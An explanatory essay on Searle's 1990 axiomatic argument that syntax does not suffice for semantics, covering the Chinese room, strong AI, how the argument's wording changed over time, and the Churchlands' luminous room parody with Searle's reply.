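# Searle's axiomatic argument that syntax does not suffice for semantics

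## The Chinese room, strong AI and the words "syntax" and "semantics"

Searle's axiomatic argument is a short derivation in the philosophy of mind. It starts from the premises that computer programs are formal, that minds have contents and that syntax does not suffice for semantics, and it concludes that running a program is not enough to have a mind. Its author, John Searle (1932–2025), was an American philosopher of language and mind who taught at the University of California, Berkeley. He published it in January 1990 in the magazine *Scientific American*, in the article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, beside an opposing article by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, *Could a Machine Think?*

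Searle's derivation is a few lines long, and almost every word in it has a technical sense. He had settled most of those senses ten years earlier, in the paper that introduced the Chinese room.

### The story of the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, disputed claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although the story never says so, because it had the sort of general information about restaurants that people use to understand such a story. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle did not attribute these claims to Schank himself, and he thought his objection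 did not depend on the details of Schank's program.

Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and could not tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, along with rules in English for matching the symbols of one batch with those of another and for handing certain symbols back in response to the third. The rules identify every symbol by its shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese.

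A person following written rules can serve as a computer for this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that Alan Turing, a founder of the theory of computation, wrote in 1948 of a "paper machine", a chess program in plain English that a person carries out by hand. The person need not know how to play chess, or even that the marks on the paper relate to chess.

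Searle concluded in 1980 that nothing can understand solely by virtue of running the right program. The man in the room has everything that a program could give a computer, yet he understands nothing, and a better program would not help because he could follow that one too. The reason Searle gave was that the symbols in a computer have "only a syntax but no semantics". His conclusion is narrower than its reputation, because it does not rule out that programs play some part in human understanding. He found it incredible that understanding English should be more of the same symbol handling, but he wrote that he had not demonstrated the contrary. He also accepted that machines can think. Brains are machines, he said, and an artificial one with the same causal powers might think as well.

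Searle soon made that reason a premise in a three-premise argument of 1984, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out and the 1990 article restates. Many critics had replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even if he does not. The argument's axioms don't mention a man or a room, so this dispute bears on them only because Searle uses the story to support one of them.

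### Strong AI, weak AI and two neighbouring theories

Searle called the view he was attacking "strong AI". In 1980 the name covered two claims made by enthusiasts, one about what the machine understands and the other about what its program explains. By 1990 he had reduced it to a single thesis about what a mind is. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, he defined strong AI as the view that all there is to having a mind is having a program. According to the *Scientific American* article, someone who thinks that a well-programmed computer might think, for all anyone knows, does not yet believe in strong AI. A believer holds that such a computer *must* think, whether it is made of silicon chips or beer cans, because thinking is nothing more than running the right program.

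Weak AI is the view that computer models are useful for studying the mind, as they are for studying the weather or the economy. It implies nothing about whether the model has a mind, and Searle did not object to it.

Strong AI in this sense is not a claim about how capable a system is. Searle stipulates that the man in the room answers as well as any native speaker, which leaves open whether anything understands Chinese. Searle had to imagine a program that could converse this well. Programs that converse fluently now exist, but their fluency alone does not settle the question, because both sides had already granted fluency for the sake of argument.

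Some researchers came close to the view. Searle credited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, with saying that computers understand in exactly the sense that people do, and he liked the statement's bluntness. Churchland and Churchland describe the research programme behind such statements as finding the function from inputs to outputs that is characteristic of intelligence, then writing an efficient program to compute it. On this plan, the machine's material was irrelevant, and so was the particular way the brain computes the function.

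Strong AI is easily confused with two broader, related theories, computationalism and functionalism. Computationalism holds that thinking is a kind of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* stresses that, on this view, the mind literally is a computing system and does not merely resemble one. Computationalists need not claim that anyone could reprogram the mind like a desktop computer. Functionalism holds that a mental state, such as a pain or a belief, is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, meaning its interactions with sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. Similarly, anything that holds a door open is a door stop, whatever its material. On the functionalist view, a creature made of silicon could therefore be in pain.

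The philosopher Hilary Putnam combined computationalism and functionalism in 1967, proposing that mental states are the internal states of something like a Turing machine. But a person can accept one theory without the other. Jerry Fodor, a longtime defender of computationalism, pointed out that it is a thesis about mental processes, whereas functionalism is about mental states.

Strong AI follows from functionalism and computationalism together. If the role that defines each mental state is a role in a computation, then whatever runs the computation has those states. Strong AI does not follow from computationalism alone, because someone may hold that the brain computes over something like sentences and that how those sentences get their meanings is a separate problem. Searle recognised that a fairly large number of people held this position. He used a separate name, cognitivism, for the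 view that the brain is a digital computer, and argued against it on other grounds.

### Programs, and what "syntax" means

A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols. The simplest model of how such rules work is the Turing machine, an idealised device that Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol; a scanner that looks at one square at a time; and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules tells it what to do. One rule might read:

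*If you are in state A and the square in front of you holds a 1, write a 0 there and go into state B.*

The rule's condition mentions only the machine's current state and the symbol under the scanner. To follow the rule, a device must be able to tell a 1 from a 0, but it does not need to know whether the 1 stands for a number, a "yes" or part of a letter in some code. If someone replaced every 1 in the machine's table and on its tape with a squiggle, and every 0 with a squoggle, the machine would go through the same steps. Every step works this way, however long the table is. Searle calls a program formal, or syntactic, because its rules identify symbols entirely by their shapes.

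Calling a program "formal" describes its rules and does not imply that its symbols lack meaning. A child who adds two long numbers in columns follows rules for digits, such as writing 2 and carrying 1 under a 7 and a 5, but the digits still name numbers. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, use addition over decimal numerals to make the point that computations can run over meaningful symbols even though the rules specify those symbols by syntax alone. Searle claims that if a program's symbols do have meaning, the program does not give it to them.

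A program is also abstract, like a recipe or a melody. A machine that carries out its steps is an implementation of it, and very different machines can implement the same program. Searle's examples are deliberately silly: water pipes, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills, and one made of toilet paper and small stones, whose construction the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had worked out in detail. Several of Searle's critics think he argues about programs but draws conclusions about their implementations.

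### How logicians separate syntax from semantics

Logicians distinguished syntax from semantics long before the Chinese room debate. They first specify symbols and rules for producing strings of them, and only then, if at all, say what the strings mean.

A toy calculus shows the procedure. It has two symbols, *o* and *x*. The starting string is a single *x*. The one rule is that you may replace *x* with *oxo*. Applying the rule again and again yields

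*x*, *oxo*, *ooxoo*, *oooxooo*,

and so on without end. One can already prove things about this calculus. It will never produce *oox*, for example, because each use of the rule adds one *o* on either side. Nobody has yet said what any of it is about, and the proof does not need to know.

The strings can be given a meaning if a row of *o*'s stands for the number of *o*'s in it, an empty row stands for zero, and *x* means "equals". The string *ooxoo* then means that two equals two. Every string that the calculus yields is now a true statement, because the first means that zero equals zero and the rule adds one to both sides, which keeps a true statement true. The calculus also yields every true statement of this form, because the rows on its two sides are equally long and applying the rule enough times produces it. So a string has the purely syntactic property of being producible by the rule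 exactly when it has the semantic property of being true.

Searle's 1990 address mentions results in logic that establish this sort of match. Within well-known limits, relations among the meanings of sentences can be mirrored exactly by relations among their shapes. He counts these results among the reasons people came to think that if a computer gets the syntax right, the semantics will take care of itself. But the match in the toy calculus depends on the meaning chosen. If *x* means "is greater than" instead, every string the calculus produces becomes false. Nothing in the symbols, the rule or the list of strings favours "equals" over "is greater than", since all three are the same under either meaning.

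In artificial languages, then, semantics is independent of syntax almost as a matter of procedure, since a logician assigns the meanings and could have assigned others. Thoughts are a harder case, because no logician assigned a meaning to the thought that it is raining.

### What Searle means by "semantics"

In the derivation, Searle uses "semantics" to mean mental content in general, including the content of perceptions and understanding as well as of thoughts expressed in words. He gives the example of thinking about the last presidential election. Words go through his mind, and they are about the election only because he attaches specific meanings to them. He attaches no such meanings to Chinese symbols.

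Content lets a mental state be about something, a property philosophers call intentionality. Beliefs, desires and intentions have it, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular does not. Searle also argues in his 1980 paper that what a person believes has no fixed shape. The belief that it is raining is the same belief whether expressed in English or Chinese, and its content makes it the belief it is.

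In logic, "syntax" refers to the rules for strings and "semantics" to an assignment of meanings to them, but Searle uses the words for the symbol manipulation that a computer does and the contents that a brain produces. He admitted in 1990 that his use was an abbreviation and said he hoped it was not misleading. Some of his critics think it was, particularly because he counts as semantics only the meaning that a state has in its own right, not the meaning that an interpreter gives it.

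### "Sufficient for" and "constitutive of"

In the derivation, Searle writes that syntax is "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for" semantics, and he says the same of programs in relation to minds. One thing is sufficient for another if having the first guarantees having the second. Being in Kyoto is sufficient for being in Japan, but it isn't what being in Japan consists in, since people in Osaka are in Japan too.

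One thing is constitutive of another if having the second consists in having the first. In chess, for example, a king that is under attack and has no legal way out is in checkmate. That position is checkmate, rather than something that causes it. Strong AI claims that programs are constitutive of minds in this sense.

Whatever is constitutive of a thing, in this sense, is also sufficient for it. A single case of the first without the second therefore shows that the first is neither constitutive of the second nor sufficient for it. Searle used the Chinese room as such a case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes a reply to critics, also from 1980, in which he explicitly argues that running a program could not be constitutive of intentionality, because an agent could run the program and still lack the right kind of intentionality.

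Programs might not be sufficient for minds even if every mind runs one. Similarly, being in Asia is not sufficient for being in Japan, yet everyone in Japan is in Asia. A computationalist who thinks a program's symbols get their meanings from something outside the program can therefore accept Searle's first conclusion and remain a computationalist.

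## Searle's position: four axioms and four conclusions

Searle opens the *Scientific American* article by granting again that machines can think, since people are machines. He then asks whether a machine could think just because it runs a program. He treats this as a separate question because it concerns programs and not the physical properties of any particular system.

He answers no, with three axioms and a conclusion:

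- Axiom 1: Computer programs are formal, or in Searle's other word, syntactic.
- Axiom 2: Human minds have semantics, by which he means mental contents.
- Axiom 3: Syntax alone is "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics."
- Conclusion 1: So programs are "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds."

He later adds Axiom 4, "Brains cause minds," and draws three more conclusions. Conclusion 2 is that any other system capable of causing minds would need causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. Conclusion 3 is that an artefact that produced mental phenomena would have to duplicate the specific causal powers of brains, and could not do so just by running a formal program. Conclusion 4 is that human brains cannot produce mental phenomena solely by running a program.

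Each axiom abbreviates a point that Searle has just explained in ordinary prose, so the meaning of the short sentences depends on those explanations.

### Why Searle thinks the first three axioms plain

Axiom 1 rests on the definition of a program. Searle infers from it that symbols and programs have no essential physical properties. A 1 can be a hole in a card, a voltage in a chip or a pebble on a square of paper, and these need not share any physical feature that makes them 1s. A 1 therefore has no physical causal powers simply as a symbol. He stresses this because people tend to identify computers with silicon chips, or to suppose that syntax is a physical phenomenon like electromagnetic radiation, with powers still to be discovered. In 1980, Searle allowed that formal properties have one power, to produce the next stage of the program while the machine is running.

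He also infers that a computer handles its symbols without regard to meaning. They can stand for whatever the programmer or the user wants, and in this sense a program "has syntax but no semantics." He had gone further in the chapter *Can Computers Think?* of *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), where he wrote that the zeroes and ones in a computer are just numerals and don't even stand for numbers. The 1990 wording is easier to defend because it lets Searle accept that the symbols in a payroll program stand for salaries and deny only that the program makes them do so.

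Searle treats Axiom 2 as a reminder of the obvious fact that thoughts are about things. His examples in 1984 were thinking about Kansas City, wishing for a cold beer and wondering whether interest rates would fall. Axiom 2 allows thoughts to have syntax too. Searle expects any thought that involves language to have syntax as well as content. He is willing to suppose that thoughts come as strings of symbols, but insists that a thought is more than its string.

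Some people dispute even this reminder. One common objection that Searle lists in 1990 is that semantics does not exist, that "mental contents" are a prescientific illusion, and that the brain contains only the kind of symbol manipulation that computers do. Someone who holds this view can accept Axiom 3 and still reject the derivation. Searle does not answer this objection separately in the article, but says that all the objections on his list fail to engage with the argument.

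Searle thinks the Chinese room demonstrated Axiom 3, that having symbols is not enough for having their meanings. In the 1980 and 1984 versions of the story, the man also receives questions in English. He answers these as any English speaker would, and he answers the Chinese ones by following the rule book. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, and the same man produces both, so neither the quality of the answers nor any general deficiency in him can explain the difference in his understanding. Searle's explanation is that the man knows what the English words mean, but the Chinese program has not given him the meaning of a single symbol.

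He also defends Axiom 3 without relying on the story. At one level, he writes, it is "true by definition," because he uses "syntax" for formal elements with no intrinsic meaning and "semantics" for phenomena with intrinsic content. He grants that someone might define the words differently. When the Churchlands object that he has assumed the point at issue, he answers that the axiom is a logical truth, and adds that one could equally well interpret the man's symbols as chess moves or stock-market predictions.

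The story plays a different role in each defence. If it demonstrates Axiom 3, then a critic who thinks that something in the room does understand Chinese is challenging the support for the axiom. If the axiom is true by definition, the story only illustrates it, and the critic's objection does not affect the axiom. Searle seems to have wanted both defences. In 1984 he said that the whole point of the parable was to remind people of a fact they had known all along.

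### What the argument leaves open

After Conclusion 1, Searle lists four points about what he has and has not proved. He has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. Any system can be described as a computer if it can be simulated computationally, and the brain can be simulated this way at some levels. So brains are computers in that sense, and they think. In *Can Computers Think?* he showed how little this sense requires by applying it to the pen on his desk, which runs a very boring program consisting of the instruction "Stay there." But a program may describe a thinking system without the thinking being the same thing as the symbol manipulation that the program specifies.

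Searle also does not try to show that only biological systems can think. Brains are the only systems known to think, but there may be others elsewhere in the universe, and people may one day build some. He calls this issue "up for grabs." In the 1984 chapter, he imagines Martians who evidently have mental lives but whose heads contain only green slime. He concludes that the slime must be able to do what brains do.

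Searle claims to have refuted strong AI only in the strict sense, on which a computer with the right program must be thinking, and not the weaker idea that it might be. He thinks the Churchlands misread him as denying, on grounds of common sense, that computers could turn out to think.

If the argument works, it shows that nobody can infer that a machine has a mind merely from the program it runs, not that any particular machine lacks one. Searle therefore regarded the state of technology as irrelevant. In 1984 he said that program size, machine speed and the invention of robots made no difference to the argument, and he expected computers to become much better at simulating human behaviour.

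### Axiom 4 and the causal powers of brains

Axiom 4, "Brains cause minds," is short for Searle's claim that neurobiological processes cause all mental phenomena, from thirst to thoughts about mathematical theorems. In his example, a peptide called angiotensin II causes certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, to fire, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. He describes this causation as running from the bottom up, because processes at the level of neurons produce mental phenomena. He admits that scientists know little about how brains produce mental states in general, but says that the mechanisms they do partly understand are very specific.

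The axiom allows for a difference between brains and programs that Conclusion 1 alone does not explain. A brain also instantiates formal patterns, which someone could write down as a program, but Searle claims that it causes mental events as well, through its particular biochemistry.

Searle regards Conclusion 2 as a trivial consequence of Axiom 4. He compares it to the point that an electric engine must have at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, though this requirement doesn't determine how the electric engine works. On this reading the conclusion is modest, because "equivalent" has to mean equivalent in whatever respect matters for producing minds. Brains have many other causal powers, such as the power to tip a scale at about three pounds, that an artificial mind would not need. Searle speaks of the "relevant" causal capacities but does not say which they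 are.

Conclusion 3 is a stronger claim, because it also draws on Conclusion 1. An engineer who wanted to build a mind would have to reproduce the relevant powers of the brain and could not do this just by writing software. Conclusion 4 combines Axiom 4 with Conclusion 1. If brains cause minds, and running a program is not enough to produce one, then brains must do more than run a program. Later sections examine whether each of these steps is valid.

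### Simulation and duplication

Searle accepts that a computer could simulate the neurons too, including their peptides, and that the simulation could be accurate down to the last synapse. He denies that it would have the effects of real neurons. A simulation of fuel oxidizing in an engine will not move a car, and a simulation of a stomach will not digest a pizza. Similarly, a pool of ping-pong balls arranged as a model of water molecules will not make anyone wet. A model is made to include only some features of the thing it models.

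Searle applies his argument to all mental activity. Some people who doubt that computers have minds accept that they can understand arithmetic or Chinese, but think only human beings can experience love, humour or existential dread. Searle rejects this distinction. He could easily program his computer to print "I love you, Suzy" or to do sums, but in his view neither program would produce the mental activity it imitates.

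Engines and stomachs both have a physical product, however, which limits what the examples can establish. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, who holds that understanding consists of relations among internal symbols, objects that a simulation can be a duplicate in the special cases of information and cognition. He argues that a photocopy of a book contains the same information as the book because copying preserves the structure that holds the information. If thinking resembles the text of a book more than it resembles digestion, a good enough simulation of thinking may be thinking.

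Searle had answered a version of this objection in 1980. He suggested that people find computer minds plausible but computer rainstorms absurd because they believe that minds and computers both process information and rainstorms do not. He argued that "information" is ambiguous. When a person does a sum, processing information includes understanding what the numerals mean. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" and prints "4", he said, has no idea that "4" means 4. If information processing does not include understanding, then computers do process information, but so do typewriters, stomachs and hurricanes, and the resemblance between computers and minds is no longer interesting.

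This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the phrase "information processing" alone. It is less effective against Rapaport, who can say that the right structure of relations among symbols, unlike the workings of a typewriter, *is* understanding. Searle needs Axiom 3 to rule that out. The engine and pizza examples therefore illustrate his conclusion for people who already accept the axiom but give others little reason to accept it.

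### The charge of hidden dualism

Searle also tries to explain why intelligent people believed something that he described in 1984 as "quite crazy from the start." He attributes this partly to leftover behaviourism, the older doctrine that scientific psychology must confine itself to observable behaviour. The Turing test, which a machine passes if an expert cannot tell its performance from a person's, encourages people to think that whatever behaves as if it understood must understand.

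The other part is a leftover dualism, a charge Searle makes in 1980, 1984 and 1990. Dualism in its classic form, which the philosopher René Descartes defended in the seventeenth century, is the view that mind and body are two different substances. Supporters of AI often attack dualism in print. Yet Searle argues that someone can hope to create a mind just by designing a program only if the mind is independent of the brain and of every other specific physical system. Nobody believes that digestion is independent of physical systems in this way. He concludes that believers in strong AI regard the mind as formal and abstract, when it is really as biological as digestion. In the 1980 paper he remarked that, as far as strong AI is concerned, an electronic machine, a Cartesian mental substance or a Hegelian world spirit could all run the same program. In 1990 he called strong AI one of the last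 gasps of an antiscientific tradition that had earlier opposed Copernicus and Darwin.

Searle acknowledged in 1980 that the dualism he attributes to strong AI is not Descartes's, since strong AI does not posit two kinds of substance. A believer in strong AI can hold that no particular material is essential to a mind and still insist that a mind needs some material, because a program does nothing until a physical machine runs it. The charge does identify a real commitment of strong AI, which is that the biology of the brain is in principle dispensable. But the two sides disagree about whether that commitment is a mistake, so calling it dualism adds little to the case against it. Searle's derivation doesn't depend on the charge, because none of the four axioms includes it.

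### How the wording changed

Searle offered several versions of this argument over thirty years, and readers who quote one often cite the source of another. The table matches the numbered statements in the 1990 article with their counterparts in the abstract of the 1980 paper and at the end of the 1984 chapter.

| 1990 article | 1984 chapter | 1980 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 (programs are formal) | Premise 3 | None |
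| Axiom 2 (minds have contents) | Premise 4 | None |
| Axiom 3 (syntax and semantics) | Premise 2 | None |
| Axiom 4 (brains cause minds) | Premise 1 | Proposition 1 |
| Conclusion 1 (programs and minds) | Conclusion 1 | Proposition 2 |
| Conclusion 2 (equivalent powers) | Conclusion 3 | Consequence 4 |
| Conclusion 3 (artificial minds) | Conclusion 4 | Consequence 5 |
| Conclusion 4 (human brains) | Conclusion 2 | Consequence 3 |

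In the 1980 abstract, Searle starts from two propositions, neither of which is about syntax. The first is that brain processes produce intentionality. The second, which later became Conclusion 1, is that instantiating a program, by which he means running it, is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. He supports the second proposition directly, using only the Chinese room story. His remark that computer symbols have a syntax but no semantics comes only near the end of the paper, as an explanation.

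In 1984 Searle made the explanation a premise, "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics," and derived the claim about programs from it. The story now had to support a general principle, which he could also defend as a "conceptual truth." He treated the other premises differently, taking it as a fact about how the world works that brains cause minds, as true by definition that programs are formal, and as an obvious fact about minds that they have contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three of these four premises for 1984. The chapter's first conclusion doesn't need the one about brains.

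Searle said in 1984 that all or nearly all of the disputants accepted these axioms. But when he listed what even hardcore AI enthusiasts accepted, he mentioned only that brain processes cause mental states and that programs are purely formal. He left the premise about syntax and semantics, which his critics have contested most, among the "other things that we know."

The 1990 article moved the brain from the beginning of the argument to the end. This makes it easier to see that Conclusion 1 does not depend on biology, so even someone who thinks minds are immaterial could accept it. Searle also strengthened the premise about syntax, from "not sufficient for" to "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for." The longer phrase matches how he was then defining strong AI. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) quotes a definition from a forthcoming paper of Searle's, on which a suitably programmed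 computer "would thereby have a mind." The computer scientist John McCarthy quotes another in his *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), on which running the right sort of program, with the right inputs and outputs, is sufficient for having mental states. Elsewhere Searle defined strong AI as the view that a program is all there is to a mind. Conclusion 1 contradicts both the claim that a program is sufficient for a mind and the claim that a mind consists in a program.

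Another change left a gap in the argument. In 1984 Searle wrote that minds have contents, but Axiom 2 covers only human minds, while Conclusion 1 is still about minds in general. He presumably thought that anything without contents would not count as a mind, but the short text does not include that assumption.

Searle was also inconsistent about whether he was discussing programs or running them. The 1980 proposition is about instantiating a program, and the 1990 article opens with a question about implementing one, but Axiom 1 and Conclusion 1 mention only programs. Taken literally, Conclusion 1 then rejects a view nobody holds, that a program could be enough for a mind without any machine running it. In his address to the American Philosophical Association the same year, Searle compressed the argument into one sentence and concluded that "the program by itself cannot constitute the mind,"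 which has the same problem.

Later versions removed the ambiguity. Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, says that he could implement any program and still not understand a word of Chinese. Searle (2008), in *Twenty-one years in the Chinese Room*, an essay that first appeared in 2002, states the fundamental claim that the formal processes "of the implemented computer program" could not by themselves guarantee mental content. He adds that running a certain program on certain hardware might be enough to cause consciousness, but that someone who says so has given up strong AI, for which the hardware doesn't matter. The new wording makes the conclusion worth denying. It also requires Axiom 1 to be true of running programs, and some of his critics think it is not.

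In the 2002 essay, Searle rests the argument on two "logical truths," that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication. The comparison with engines and stomachs, which he used in 1990 to help explain his opponents' mistake, is now one of the argument's foundations. "Syntax is not semantics" is also weaker than Axiom 3. An opponent could agree that syntax and semantics are different and still hold that enough of the right syntax brings semantics with it, so the derivation needs the stronger wording of 1990. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle described a further claim, that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, as a natural extension of the argument and not a part of it.

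In a 2010 version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle stated explicitly why he thought that running the program would not help. He wrote that "same implemented program" defines an equivalence class, a group whose members count as alike in one chosen respect. The beer-can computer and the silicon one belong to the same class if they go through the same formal steps, however they differ physically. We therefore cannot infer a machine's specific physical powers from its membership in the class, and Searle believed that minds depend on such powers. In this version he also said that running a program is insufficient "for consciousness or intentionality," although none of the 1990 axioms mentions consciousness.

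## The Churchlands' position: the luminous room and Searle's reply

Paul and Patricia Churchland, whose article *Scientific American* printed beside Searle's, are philosophers at the University of California, San Diego, who draw heavily on neuroscience. They oppose Searle's argument but agree that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese, neither the man nor the room as a whole. They also reject the Turing test as a sufficient condition for conscious intelligence, and they expect classical AI, the project of producing a mind by writing rules for manipulating symbols, to fail. But they don't think Searle's derivation gives anyone a reason to expect that failure. They think the fault lies in Axiom 3. Perhaps it is true, they write, but Searle "cannot rightly pretend to know that it is."

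### The complaint about Axiom 3

Classical AI built on two results in the theory of computation. Church's thesis holds that any function a person could work out by rote can be computed by applying a finite set of rules again and again, each time to the previous results. Turing proved that a very simple symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any such set of rules. If people's responses to the world follow some function of this kind, however complicated, then some program could reproduce those responses, including everything a person might say in a Turing test.

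Both results are about behaviour, so classical AI needed a further assumption to get from behaviour to minds. It assumed that the right "internal dance of syntactic elements," suitably connected to inputs and outputs, can produce the same cognitive states that people have. Axiom 3 contradicts this assumption. The Churchlands conclude that Searle begs the question, because he takes as a premise that the idea the research was meant to explore is false.

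The Churchlands add that Axiom 3 carries "90 percent of the weight" of Conclusion 1. Replacing "syntax" with "programs" and "semantics" with "minds" in Axiom 3 gives Conclusion 1 almost word for word, and Axioms 1 and 2 do little more than justify the substitution. The premises of any valid argument have to add up to its conclusion, so this closeness is a flaw only if Searle lacks independent support for the axiom. He offers the story of the room as support, so the Churchlands try to show that a story of this kind cannot support an axiom of this kind.

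### The luminous room

The Churchlands begin with people who made similar mistakes. The philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could by themselves be sound. The poets William Blake and Johann Wolfgang von Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could be light. In the twentieth century some people still could not imagine that lifeless matter, however organised, might amount to life. The Churchlands then write an argument about light that copies Searle's wording line by line.

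| | Searle's derivation | The luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Computer programs are formal (syntactic). | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Axiom 2 | Human minds have mental contents (semantics). | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics. | Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance. |
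| Conclusion 1 | Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. | Electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light. |

The Churchlands imagine a critic putting this argument to James Clerk Maxwell shortly after 1864, when Maxwell had suggested that light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. To support the third axiom, the critic describes a man in a dark room pumping a bar magnet or a charged object up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. But it stays dark, as anyone who has played with magnets would expect, and the critic declares it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

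The man is producing electromagnetic waves, but they are too long and too weak for the human retina to detect, so he sees nothing. A wave's length is its speed divided by its frequency, and electromagnetic waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second. If he pumps the magnet once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon. Visible light oscillates about 5 × 10^14 times a second, so its waves are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long.

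The Churchlands then consider how Maxwell could reply. He might object that the man is pumping too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15. The critic would answer that frequency does not matter, because the room already contains everything that Maxwell's theory says is essential to light. Searle likewise insists that the slowness of the Chinese room is irrelevant, since a slow thinker is still a thinker. Or Maxwell might say, correctly, that the room is full of luminance too feeble to notice, but in the 1860s people would have laughed at him and told him that it was pitch-black in there.

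He must then insist on three things. First, the third axiom is false and begs the question, though it seems plausible. Second, the magnet experiment shows nothing about the nature of light. Third, to settle the matter, scientists have to investigate whether electromagnetic waves, under the right conditions, behave exactly as light does.

In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves with electrical circuits and showed that they reflect, refract and interfere like light. Hertz's waves were also invisible, but by then the comparison with light did not depend on seeing them.

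The Churchlands recommend that defenders of classical AI give Maxwell's three answers. The Chinese room may look "semantically dark," they say, but this proves little, because nobody yet has more than a commonsense understanding of meaning. They accuse Searle of exploiting this ignorance.

### Searle's reply

Searle treats the luminous room as a variant of the systems reply, the objection that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man does not. He takes the Churchlands to be suggesting that shuffling the symbols might produce some undetected understanding, and that later research might show that meaning consists of syntax, just as earlier research showed that light consists of electromagnetic radiation. He answers that an argument from analogy is weak until someone establishes that the two cases are alike, and he thinks these two are not.

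Searle replies that the electromagnetic account of light is "a causal story right down to the ground," whereas symbols as such have no comparable causal powers. Physicists in 1864 still had a great deal to find out about electromagnetic waves, but Searle thinks there is nothing left to find out about 0s and 1s, because their only relevant properties are abstract ones that mathematicians already know well.

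Searle also asks what the undetected Chinese thinking would consist of, and what would make the man's symbol manipulations *Chinese* thoughts. Searle thinks the programmers' intentions cannot do this, because the chess and stock-market interpretations fit the symbols just as well. Light does not present this problem, because a wave's frequency does not depend on how anyone interprets it.

Searle then considers whether the causal powers of real computers could rescue the analogy. Computers, including his own, give off heat, a humming noise and sometimes crunching sounds. He concedes that no logical reason prevents them from also giving off consciousness, although he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. But any such consciousness would come from the hardware, so it would not support strong AI.

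Searle concludes that the Churchlands face a dilemma. If "syntax" refers to an abstract mathematical pattern, it has no causal powers, and the comparison with electromagnetism fails. If it refers to the machine's physical workings, the comparison may succeed, but it no longer bears on strong AI. Many critics reply that a running program fits neither description, because it determines which hardware states will cause which others.

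Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Searle's side in *From Maps to Metabolism*, building on Alexander Lerchner's work on the "abstraction fallacy," the mistake of treating an abstract computational description as if it were a physical process. They argue that the physical facts alone do not determine what a system computes, because someone has to choose which of its states to count, where its boundary lies and how to map the states onto symbols. A wave has a frequency without anyone making such choices. If Bishop and Nasuto are right, syntax could not stand to meaning as electromagnetism stands to light, since a machine would have no syntax until somebody described it that way. But this argument needs more than Axiom 3. It also needs the claim that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. Searle himself regarded that claim as an addition to the derivation, and many people who accept Axiom 3 reject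 it.

### Testing the parody and the reply

The parody shows that a premise like Axiom 3 can look certain, with a vivid story behind it, and still be false, but not that Axiom 3 itself is false. We know that the parody's third axiom is false only because physicists discovered that light is electromagnetic waves, and nobody has made a comparable discovery about syntax and meaning.

An argument of the same form can have a true third axiom. Photographs are images, meals have nourishment, and images by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for nourishment, so photographs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for meals. No future research on photographs threatens this conclusion. The form of the argument therefore does not settle whether Axiom 3 resembles the claim about forces or the claim about images, and one has to examine syntax and meaning themselves to find out.

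Searle argues in reply that syntax lacks the kind of properties that made the discovery about light possible. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that meaning probably consists of syntax because light turned out to consist of electromagnetic waves. It doesn't answer the more modest use of the parody, which borrows only the form of Searle's argument and the way he supports it. For that use, the Churchlands don't need symbols to resemble magnets. They need only point out that "the room seems dark, so nothing of the right kind is happening in it" was a bad inference about the luminous room, and ask why a similar inference should be a good one about the Chinese room.

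Searle does not explicitly give the best answer to that question. The man with the magnet does not meet a requirement of Maxwell's theory, because he cannot move his arm 5 × 10^14 times a second. But the man in the Chinese room does everything that strong AI requires, because Searle lets its supporters choose the program he runs.

The Churchlands could object that the man in the Chinese room works too slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker endorsed their luminous room parody in 1997 for this reason. On his view, we no longer call a computation understanding when it is slowed down, just as we no longer see electromagnetic waves as light when they are slowed down. However, a slow program goes through the same steps as a fast one, whereas a wave that oscillates once a second is a different wave from visible light. The philosopher Tim Maudlin,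 whom the encyclopedia also cites, argues that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition on thinking. Pinker's point may well explain why people are reluctant to say that the Chinese room understands, but it doesn't give them a reason to say that it does.

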